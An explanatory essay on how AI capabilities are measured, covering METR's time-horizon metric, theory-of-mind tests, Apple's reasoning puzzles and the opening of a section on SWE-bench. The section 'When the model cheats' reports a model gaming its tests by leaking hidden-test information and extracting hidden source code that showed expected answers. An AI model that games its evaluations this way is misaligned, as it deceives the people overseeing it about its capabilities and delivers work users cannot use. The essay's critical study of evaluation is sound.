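*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a program that converts data between formats takes 56 minutes, and making a trading simulation run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

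METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed them. It defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. Researchers estimated the length of tasks without a successful timed attempt.

The model then tries each task about eight times, and each try counts as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer. METR summarises the fall with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success to near-certain failure, plotted against the logarithm of human time:

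p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person. The values of h and β are fitted to match the model's results as closely as possible. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply the predicted chance of success falls as t increases.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. In the notes to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running list of results, METR says that models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the model's chance of success on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had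 mixed results on the rest.

The testing software makes comparatively little difference. When METR (2026) moved its original tasks to new software, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 289 minutes to 270, well within the margin of error.

### Hours and minutes from one curve

The formula becomes simpler in terms of odds. The odds of success are (h/t)^β, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Setting (h/t)^β to 4 gives the 80% horizon:

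t = h / 4^(1/β)

On the original suite, METR put Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. The ratio is about 10.7, or 3.4 doublings of task length. Over those 3.4 doublings the odds fall from 4 to 1 to even, which is a drop of 1.39 in their natural logarithm, or about 0.4 per doubling. In other words, each time the task gets twice as long, the odds of success fall by a third. (In the formula, β is about 0.58.)

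That is enough to work out the task length for any success rate:

| Required success rate | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 95% | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

METR published only the 80% and 50% figures. The others come from extending the same curve, and the last one is well beyond the longest task in the suite, which takes about 30 hours. Someone who says Opus 4.5 can do five-hour tasks and someone who says it can do half-hour tasks may therefore be using the same data and differ only in the success rate they require.

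The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has objected to the 50% success threshold. A company that gave the model five-hour jobs would have to find and redo the half it got wrong, and finding that half might take as long as doing the work.

METR doesn't defend a 50% success rate as a standard for practical use. In a note for METR (2026) on the method's limitations, one of the method's main authors writes that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also writes that people can't safely hand a model every task shorter than its horizon. But METR can't publish a 99% horizon. He estimates that measuring one would take around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98% and its 99% horizon would be zero.

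So Marcus is right about how reliable models are now, and METR agrees with him. His objection matters less to someone who wants to know how fast models are improving, because requiring 80% success instead of 50% shortens every model's time horizon but leaves the growth rate about the same. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days since 2019 and the 80% horizon every 204 days.

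Switching to the 80% horizon doesn't fully solve the problem either. The curve has only two parameters, so a model's results on very short tasks affect its horizon on long ones. Models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A steep logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting the curve to them flattens it. In a March analysis, METR (2026) replaced Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to nine.

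The same analysis explains a mistake that METR corrected that month. METR's fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the fitted curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised their 80% horizons. The Opus 4.5 figures above predate the correction, so the tenfold gap between them is probably a little too wide. But even after the correction, Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour, so the correction doesn't close the gap.

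METR also tried a version in which every model has the same slope, and this version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. If one slope suits all models, the 80% horizon is always the 50% horizon divided by the same number. Readers would then learn nothing new about any particular model from its 80% horizon, although they would still see how much the horizon depends on the required success rate.

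### When the model cheats

OpenAI gave the model Sol to METR for testing before release. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

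METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | none given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. At those rates, the gap equals 13 to 20 months of progress.

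METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, because the result depends too much on how testers detect and treat cheating, and 270 hours is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. In May it had added a warning to its list of results that anything above 16 hours is unreliable. Discarding the cheating runs left no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. Even the 11.3-hour figure has an interval that reaches 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* used that figure to place Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the interval is too wide to support a ranking.

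How to score cheating depends on the claim being made. A customer who wants the work done as instructed should count it as failure, because a program that copies the expected answer is no use to them. But a run in which the model cheated doesn't show that it would have failed without cheating. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, such a run probably isn't an attempt at the task, so the evaluator should discard it. That is fair in principle but probably biases the result here, because if Sol cheated most on tasks it found hard, discarding those runs removes many likely failures and raises the horizon. Counting cheating as success measures whether the model can get a passing grade by any means. That might interest someone studying how models get round restrictions, but hours of programming work are an odd unit for measuring that ability.

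Part of the disagreement is about facts that testers could check. METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so it could close the loopholes, state the rules more plainly and run the same tasks again. This might greatly reduce the cheating, but it wouldn't settle how to score what remained.

METR still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

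### How much the trend can bear

Most of the detailed criticism concerns the tasks and the people timed on them. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite took people between one and four hours, the range that contained the horizons of the best models of 2025. Because these tasks are so few and their topics are known, a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar material, perhaps without meaning to.

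Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes if METR leaves out the 34 public tasks, and nearly all of the fall comes from a set of five machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five problems. METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work. That seems plausible. If so, five tasks can move the headline figure by almost five hours without anyone gaming the test.

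The human timings are another weak point. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a very small and biased sample of its peers. In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but people had completed timed runs on only five of those 31, and researchers estimated the lengths of the rest. METR's later analysis found that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths probably include many overestimates, which inflate the strongest models' horizons. METR's rough correction would cut those models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60% reduction.

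These are serious problems for anyone who wants to know a particular model's horizon. The interval for Opus 4.5 on the original suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the METR author writes that he has no idea whether the true value is 3.5 hours or 6.5. In *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, another critic complains that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was obviously better. The overlap is a little misleading, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise both models' figures, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. The METR author sees little point in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

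The long-run trend is more robust. Going from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes to a working month of 167 hours takes 5.1 doublings, or about 33 months at one doubling every 196 days, METR's estimate for the whole period since 2019. If Opus 4.5's real horizon were twice or half as long, the date would move by one doubling time, about six months. This is why METR says it trusts the slope more than any single point on it.

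But the recent rate is less certain than the long-run one. At the 89-day doubling time that METR estimated for models released since 2024, the same 5.1 doublings would take 15 months. This estimate uses fewer models and depends more on long tasks whose lengths are themselves estimates. One METR staff member has pointed out that if METR has systematically misjudged those lengths, it could have misjudged the acceleration too. Changing the task suite in January also shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, partly by lowering the horizons of older models. Forecasters have nonetheless relied on the faster rate. *METR Time Horizons* converts it into growth of about ten times a year, compared with 3.3 times under the original estimate.

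### Whether a doubling is always the same size

Even a precise trend in time horizons might not be a trend in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has a proper scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the thermometer, but nobody knows whether going from 40% to 50% on a benchmark is the same improvement as going from 80% to 90%, because the gap depends on which questions the designers happened to include. According to Lewis, scores can usually show that one model is better than another, but not that progress is speeding up or slowing down, since this requires comparing the sizes of two improvements.

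METR's measure is open to the same objection, even though minutes are a real unit, because they measure human labour rather than capability. Progressing from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be harder or easier than progressing from 16 hours to 32, but the chart's logarithmic scale shows them as equal steps.

To see the effect of that choice, suppose a suite's tasks range in length from one second to 30 hours and are spread evenly over the nearly 17 doublings in between. Solving another 6% of the tasks then roughly doubles a model's time horizon. If models improve by six percentage points every few months, the same results will show linear growth on a chart of scores and exponential growth on a chart of time horizons. *How to game the METR plot* suggests, for a similar reason, that the horizon may add little to plain accuracy.

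That goes a bit too far, because the time horizon adds how long the tasks take humans. Unlike a percentage, this indicates how large a piece of someone's work the model could take over. METR's long-run trend is good evidence that those pieces have been getting exponentially larger. Whether "capability" has also grown exponentially depends partly on how we define a unit of it, and METR's data can't determine that definition.

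### From tidy tasks to jobs

A trend can be used to forecast automation only if the tasks resemble the jobs. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they were improving at a similar rate on both. In follow-up work, METR found that models' measured performance dropped substantially when it judged results holistically rather than with automatic checks.

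How long a task takes also depends on how familiar the person is with the work. On a few pieces of real work from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Models performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours. Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. When METR applied its method to using a computer by looking at the screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software.

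The strongest outside evidence comes from AI companies' own research. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that models reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He compares these with 80% horizons extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, which are 41 times longer than the Google figure and 33 times longer than the OpenAI one. Some of that gap may arise because newcomers take longer than insiders to do the same task. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect the time its own researchers would need, METR's factor of 5 to 18 for this difference would reduce the 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

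Naam also argues that performance on real work is improving much more slowly than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives some of the underlying figures. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A crude fit of METR's curve to those two points for each month shows the 50% horizon rising from about 50 minutes to over two hours. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is not far from METR's trend. The 80% horizon, however, rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

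If that is roughly right, the choice of success rate affects the measured speed of progress as well as its level. The curve for OpenAI's real tasks became shallower because the models improved more on long tasks than the old slope predicted. METR had found the same growth at 50% and 80%, but on its own tasks and for earlier models. Forecasters who assume that reliability on real work will keep pace with the headline horizon should probably check that assumption first. Success also varied widely around the average. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

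METR has responded by changing its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months.

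The update adds much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam and the other critics would expect models to do worse on tasks that call for judgement, because companies can train them heavily on work that a computer can check. Since this gap appears in METR's own results, it can't be put down to one company's way of recording its work.

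METR and its critics agree on most of the facts about the 50% bar. They disagree about what should count as "can do" and about whether the figure should track a trend, forecast automation or describe present reliability. Publishing the 80% horizon beside the 50% one has made the choice of bar visible but hasn't ended the argument. Similarly, METR's three figures for Sol show that there is a choice in how to treat cheating, but they haven't settled it. The true length of long tasks and how well the trend carries over to real work are still in dispute, although more timed runs and company records could narrow these factual disagreements.

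## Theory of mind and reasoning puzzles: what success and failure prove

METR measures how much work a model gets done and mostly leaves aside how the model does it. Psychologists and many people who study machine reasoning want to know how, and this has led to two long arguments. One began when language models passed tests that psychologists use to find out whether children understand other people's beliefs. The other began when researchers at Apple reported that models trained to reason step by step broke down on simple puzzles. Both times, critics soon changed the test a little and got the opposite result.

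### The popcorn bag

Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what others believe, want or feel. The classic test is a story about two sisters, Sally and Anne. Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who says Sally will look on the table understands that Sally has a false belief.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave written tests of this kind to 11 language models in a study released in 2023 and published in 2024. In one story, a bag is full of popcorn but labelled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside it, reads the label. The model has to work out what she thinks is in the bag. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report that GPT-4 solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. Kosinski concluded that either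 theory of mind had emerged in the models on its own, or the classic tests don't measure it in people.

Tomer Ullman, the last of those three researchers, had responded in 2023 by making the bag transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label shouldn't fool her. Models that had passed the original test still answered that she would expect chocolate. A model can get Sam's belief right in the original story just by repeating the label, but that shortcut gives the wrong answer when the bag is transparent.

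However, a later experiment by Strachan and colleagues found that people also do worse on altered stories, though models did significantly worse than people. A model might fail because it can't work out what Sam believes, or because it doesn't connect "transparent" with what she can see. The wording may also mislead, as in a version Hu and colleagues imagine, which adds that Sam can't smell or taste the contents. Readers assume that writers mention things for a reason, so they might take this as a hint that Sam can learn about the contents only from the label, whereas a child watching the scene with puppets would get no such hint.

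### Matching answers or matching computations

Hu and colleagues think researchers disagree about whether models have theory of mind largely because they define it differently. People observe someone's actions and form a belief about that person's mind. Under one definition, a model has theory of mind if it arrives at the same belief, and under another, it must also get there by the same kind of computation. Hu and colleagues write that most positive claims are based on matching answers, while most negative ones try to show that the computation differs. Both could be right, since a model could give the same answers as people but compute them differently.

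They illustrate the gap with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Touching the dot is supposed to show self-recognition. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot, and the robot would pass. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognises itself, but the test might still work well on children, who don't contain that program. So Kosinski's two options weren't the only ones. A false-belief test can be valid for people even if a model passes it in some uninteresting way.

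This diagnosis explains less of the dispute than it seems to. If a person says that Sam expects popcorn and the model says chocolate, the model has failed to match the person's answer, and someone who cares only about behaviour should count that against it. Some of the other negative results in Hu and colleagues' own survey are also about behaviour. In one study, GPT-3 struggled to match people on false-belief tasks. In another, GPT-4 beat people at sixth-order inferences (what A thinks that B thinks that C thinks, and so on), but in a third, models got worse with every order added. Different definitions of theory of mind can't explain these mixed results, though differences in the models and tasks may account for much of the variation.

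Chalmers's method of banning the contested term helps here. Without the phrase "has theory of mind", Kosinski and Ullman can agree about how the models answered the opaque-bag and transparent-bag stories. They could still disagree about how a model would do on a hundred new, unwritten stories. This disagreement is factual, and it matters to anyone who wants to rely on the model.

Psychologists don't agree on what people compute, so there is also no agreed human computation for a model to match. Hu and colleagues list several proposals. People may work back from an action to its causes using a rough theory of how beliefs and desires produce actions, imagine themselves making the other person's decision, or simply associate visible cues with states of mind. The benchmarks these researchers recommend test something slightly different. One of them, AGENT, can train a system on scenes in which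 a character crosses a bridge to avoid walking round a pit, then test it on scenes in which the character goes through a hole in a barrier. A system that had learned that agents save effort should handle both, whether or not it learned this the way people do.

### Retesting with newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date, but giving the same stories to a 2026 model wouldn't show much, because the stories and their alterations have been public for years. Hu and colleagues call one version of this problem "training away." A company updates its model on the items the model failed, and the model improves on those items without getting better at working out beliefs. They compare it to a multiplication program that stores every product it got wrong and never learns to multiply. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed while researchers study them.

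New stories don't remove every shortcut either. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom, a model asked where Anne will look may answer "the kitchen" only because that's where forks usually are.

The amount of reasoning a model is allowed to do also affects the result. *Think Fast* (2026) tested models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reached a normalised accuracy of 38.0% on Sally-Anne stories, and repeating the question in the prompt tended to lower its score slightly. Normalised scores usually put random guessing at zero, so this figure isn't comparable with Kosinski's 75%. The best models in the study could reliably follow a chain of five or six lookups. That might be enough for a simple story, although looking up links isn't the same as keeping track of who saw what. A low score under these conditions is weak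 evidence of how the same model would do with time to reason.

### Apple's puzzles

The second dispute is about large reasoning models, which do get that time because they write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. By 2025 they were scoring well on competition mathematics. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) suspected that contamination explained some of this success. Models did worse on one competition's 2025 exam papers than on its 2024 papers, although human contestants did better. So the Apple team used four puzzles that it could make harder one piece at a time, and wrote simulators to check every move.

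In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, the player makes red and blue checkers on a line swap sides. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks into a given order.

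The team gave reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. Claude and DeepSeek could produce up to 64,000 tokens of output. The team also tested versions of these two models without the long reasoning, which did as well as the reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles but worse on medium ones. Past a certain size, all the models scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, this happened at around eight disks.

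The models also wrote less reasoning as they neared the point of collapse, even though most of the allowed length remained. When the researchers put the solution algorithm in the prompt, the models' performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers took this as a sign that the models are limited in their ability to follow logical steps, since carrying out a method should be easier than discovering one.

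That is a fair inference for the Tower of Hanoi, where the algorithm produces the moves directly. It's weaker for Checker Jumping, which the team later added to show that the finding was general. The pseudocode for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Following it by hand could take far more steps than the solution has, so it's not very surprising that giving it to the model didn't help.

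### The replies, and the replies to the replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal written largely by the model Claude Opus, appeared within days. It pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, and that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving such puzzles. The revised version of Apple's paper drops these puzzles but keeps its conclusion, on the grounds that most models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes 11 crossings.

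Lawsen's other main objection was that the models were running out of tokens. An early draft assumed that a model rewrites its whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. Readers objected that models don't do this. The corrected estimate is about ten tokens a move, so 12 disks need some 41,000 tokens, comfortably within the limit. Lawsen accepted that the collapse comes well before the limit and argued instead that models choose to stop early. In one transcript, a model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop there to keep the answer short.

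Stopping early would explain incomplete answers but not illegal moves. In their revision, Shojaee and colleagues report that with ten disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 100, about a tenth of the way through the solution.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran few trials. That solution has 32,767 moves and would take roughly 330,000 tokens to write out, so the models could not have listed it in full. The test shows that models can state the method, but there was little reason to doubt this because, as Apple's researchers noted, the algorithm is in many textbooks.

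Later in 2025, a Spanish team, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, tested the output-limit explanation in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time, with a fresh request for each batch. This should have fixed the problem if length were the only cause, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without progress. The experiment is good evidence against the output-limit explanation, but it may have added a new difficulty, because a model that starts from a half-finished position has to work out where it is in the plan.

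On River Crossing, the same team found nearly the reverse of Apple's result. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini succeeded with up to 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the large puzzles used a boat for four. Two pairs can row over and one pair can row back to fetch the next, so nobody is ever separated from their agent. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, all much alike. The hardest puzzles for Gemini had four or five pairs and a boat for three, and these have few valid solutions. Still, it solved the three-pair puzzle without much trouble, so not every model of the time showed the early failures that Apple fell back on.

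### A thousand moves without a slip

A player must move all the smaller disks out of the way before moving the largest one, then stack them back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.

Apple's simulator counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single wrong move, and the ten-disk puzzle takes at least 1,023 moves. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, and its errors are independent, its chance of a perfect run is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 99% per move, the chance is about 3 in 100,000. A model could therefore score zero on ten disks even if it almost always gets the next move right.

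The arithmetic shows how harsh the scoring is, but it doesn't explain Claude's results well, because something about the bigger puzzles made errors more likely on each move. Claude was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. If "nearly perfect" means 95%, independent errors at the same rate would give it a 66% chance with eight disks and 18% with ten. It scored close to zero on both. With 12 disks, it also sometimes went wrong before move 50, though it had got past move 100 with ten.

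Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that the independent-error formula fits badly, and they offer a replacement. A language model decides at each step which parts of the preceding text to draw on, through a mechanism called attention. They suggest that attention is always slightly off, that the errors are correlated and add up over a long text, and that the output goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two parameters, a noise rate and a number q that reflects how many wrong alternatives compete with the right one. If q is 2, it reduces to

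a = 1 − 2^(−(m/c)²)

where a is the chance of a perfect answer, c is the length of the task and m is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The table compares this with independent errors for an imaginary model whose m is 100 moves.

| Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
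| 400 | 6% | 4% |

As the errors accumulate, scores stay near perfect for a long stretch and then fall steeply. On a chart this looks like a sudden loss of ability, though the noise rate never changes.

To test the idea on the Tower of Hanoi, the two researchers numbered the disks at random, so that a memorised solution would be useless, and gave the models a simple rule for choosing which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell as the solutions got longer, roughly along the predicted curve. They conclude that the collapse Apple reported comes from accumulated small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

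A well-fitting curve is only indirect evidence of what happens inside a model, and a version of the formula with less correlated errors fitted about as well. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow a fixed method. (Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models they tested.) Their best evidence is probably a remedy the theory suggested. If misdirected attention causes the errors, labelling each digit with its place should help. When they had the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, it overtook Pro.

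Apple's revised paper reports that DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the team switched off random sampling and had it always pick the most likely next token. That result doesn't rule this account out, because switching off sampling doesn't remove noise in the calculations that determine which token is most likely.

Even if Raju and Netrapalli are right about the cause, someone could reasonably argue that losing track of the disks and failing to notice *is* a failure of reasoning. *BeyondBench* (2025) prints a run in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, attempts a seven-disk puzzle that needs 127 moves. At move 23 it illegally puts disk 5 on disk 3, then continues for 40 more moves and reports that it has finished. A careful person also makes mistakes, but would probably check the board.

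### With and without tools

Models have improved a great deal since, but the collapse persists. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different multi-step task. (OOD, or out-of-distribution, means unlike the training data.) Without tools, Sol got all ten problems right at a depth of 15, and Opus got six. At 127, each got 3 out of 100, and at 255, Sol got one and Opus got none. All the deep runs finished, so cut-off answers can't explain the result. With tools, accuracy was 88% even on a conservative count, compared with 1% without them.

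As with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3, which figure to use depends on the purpose, and someone who only wants a problem solved will use the 88%. Shojaee and colleagues want to know what the model understands, and they compare themselves to a teacher who asks students to integrate by hand although software could do it instantly. The comparison is good, but it slightly weakens their case, because the teacher also lets students use paper and doesn't fail one who sets up the integral correctly but makes a sign error several pages later.

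### Excuses and shortcuts

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, think that researchers question a model's successes more readily than its failures. They describe two forms of anthropocentric bias, the habit of holding models to human standards without good reason. "Auxiliary oversight" means assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, when something incidental may have caused it. "Mechanistic chauvinism" means dismissing a success because the model's method differs from the human one.

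A language model may answer badly when asked which of two sentences is better English. Yet when researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied", it often favours the correct one. Answering the question requires a separate skill, making judgements about grammar. In another case, people seemed to beat models at sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. Once a researcher put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

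The opposite error is to mistake a shortcut for an ability, as with the robot at the mirror. Millière and Rathkopf accept that this is an error too. In their view, a model that looks up sums in a giant table can't add, because it fails on any sum that isn't in the table. But a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no human does it that way. Requiring an ability to extend to new cases is a looser criterion than requiring it to match human computations. It seems better for most purposes, because researchers can test it without first settling how people do the task.

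The concept of auxiliary demands doesn't settle the argument about Apple's puzzles. On Millière and Rathkopf's account, a demand is auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability in question. Writing out 1,023 moves plainly lowers performance, but the two sides dispute whether it's separate from reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues count carrying out logical steps as part of reasoning, while Lawsen calls it typing. Because they disagree about what reasoning includes, more runs won't resolve the dispute.

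### When no result could count against a claim

Any failure can be excused as "only performance", just as anyone can always call for another round of elicitation. The Tower of Hanoi dispute shows that this excuse can be reasonable when it makes predictions that can be tested. One explanation for the failures was that the models had hit their output limits, which implied that shorter answers would help. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tried shorter answers and found that they didn't help enough, which made that explanation much weaker. The explanation that replaced it, noise, also makes predictions that could fail.

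Blaming a model's failure on something other than a lack of ability is unconvincing when defenders name no cause, or name a new one after each failed test. They should say in advance what is interfering and what result would change their minds. Any change made to remove the interference must also leave the model to solve the problem itself. If a prompt supplies each next step, success shows only that the model can copy.

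The same approach would help with the popcorn bag. If someone thinks a model failed because it didn't grasp what "transparent" implies, a tester can ask it separately whether Sam can see the popcorn. If the model says yes but still says she expects chocolate, that explanation no longer holds. Hu and colleagues recommend control questions like this, along with measuring human performance instead of assuming it would be perfect.

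Critics can make their position just as hard to refute by calling every success a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf point out that if an ability is defined as requiring a brain, then no computer can have it, and no experiment is needed to show that. Critics who think a model's success on false-belief stories isn't genuine should be able to describe a success they would accept as genuine.

### Looking inside the model

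Evidence from a model's internals could sometimes show directly whether a model that fails a test nevertheless has the ability being tested. The clearest case that Millière and Rathkopf cite is a small model trained on modular addition (addition that wraps round, like hours on a clock). Researchers found that the model had already formed a general method while it was still getting new problems wrong, because answers it had memorised earlier were interfering. As the memorised answers faded, its performance on new problems improved.

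Nobody can yet read a large model so easily. Hu and colleagues mention a study which found that models' internal states carry information about whether a character's belief is true or false. That's suggestive, but a model can carry information it never uses, and Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers may find human-looking features because they went looking for them. A stronger test would alter whatever part of the model seems to record what Sam has seen. If the model then changed its answer about her belief but not about what was in the bag, that would be good evidence that it tracks the two separately.

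For the Tower of Hanoi, researchers could try to decode the model's internal record of where each disk is after every move. If that record becomes inaccurate before the first illegal move, it would support the noise account. If it stays accurate and the model breaks the rule anyway, the error has another cause. Either finding would be real progress on the facts, but it wouldn't settle whether a general method quite unlike ours should count as theory of mind, or whether a system can lose track of the disks and still count as reasoning.

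The dispute over theory of mind is partly factual, about how far the models' success extends to new stories, and partly about what should count as theory of mind. Neither part is resolved. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, critics' corrections and a replication established that some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible and that output limits don't explain the failures at eight disks. The two sides still apply different criteria for reasoning, and they disagree about tools partly because they want the test for different purposes.

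## SWE-bench: passing the tests and writing usable code

The SWE-bench benchmark gives models reported bugs in real software and grades their fixes by running tests. Apple's simulators could check each puzzle move against fixed rules, but programmers usually write software tests with one fix in mind. Such tests can reject a different fix that works or accept one that no project would want. Reviewers have learned a good deal about how often the tests are faulty by inspecting the items one at a time, but people still disagree about whether code that passes is good enough to count as software engineering.

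### From a bug report to a test item

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where users report faults by opening an "issue". A programmer with a fix proposes the change to the code in a "pull request". The project's maintainers review the request, often ask for revisions, and merge it into the main version once they are satisfied.

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from resolved issues in 12 Python projects and the pull requests that fixed them. For each issue, the model gets the issue's text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The scoring program applies the patch and runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. The other group passed before and should still pass, which guards against patches that break something else.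 The patch has to pass every test in both groups.

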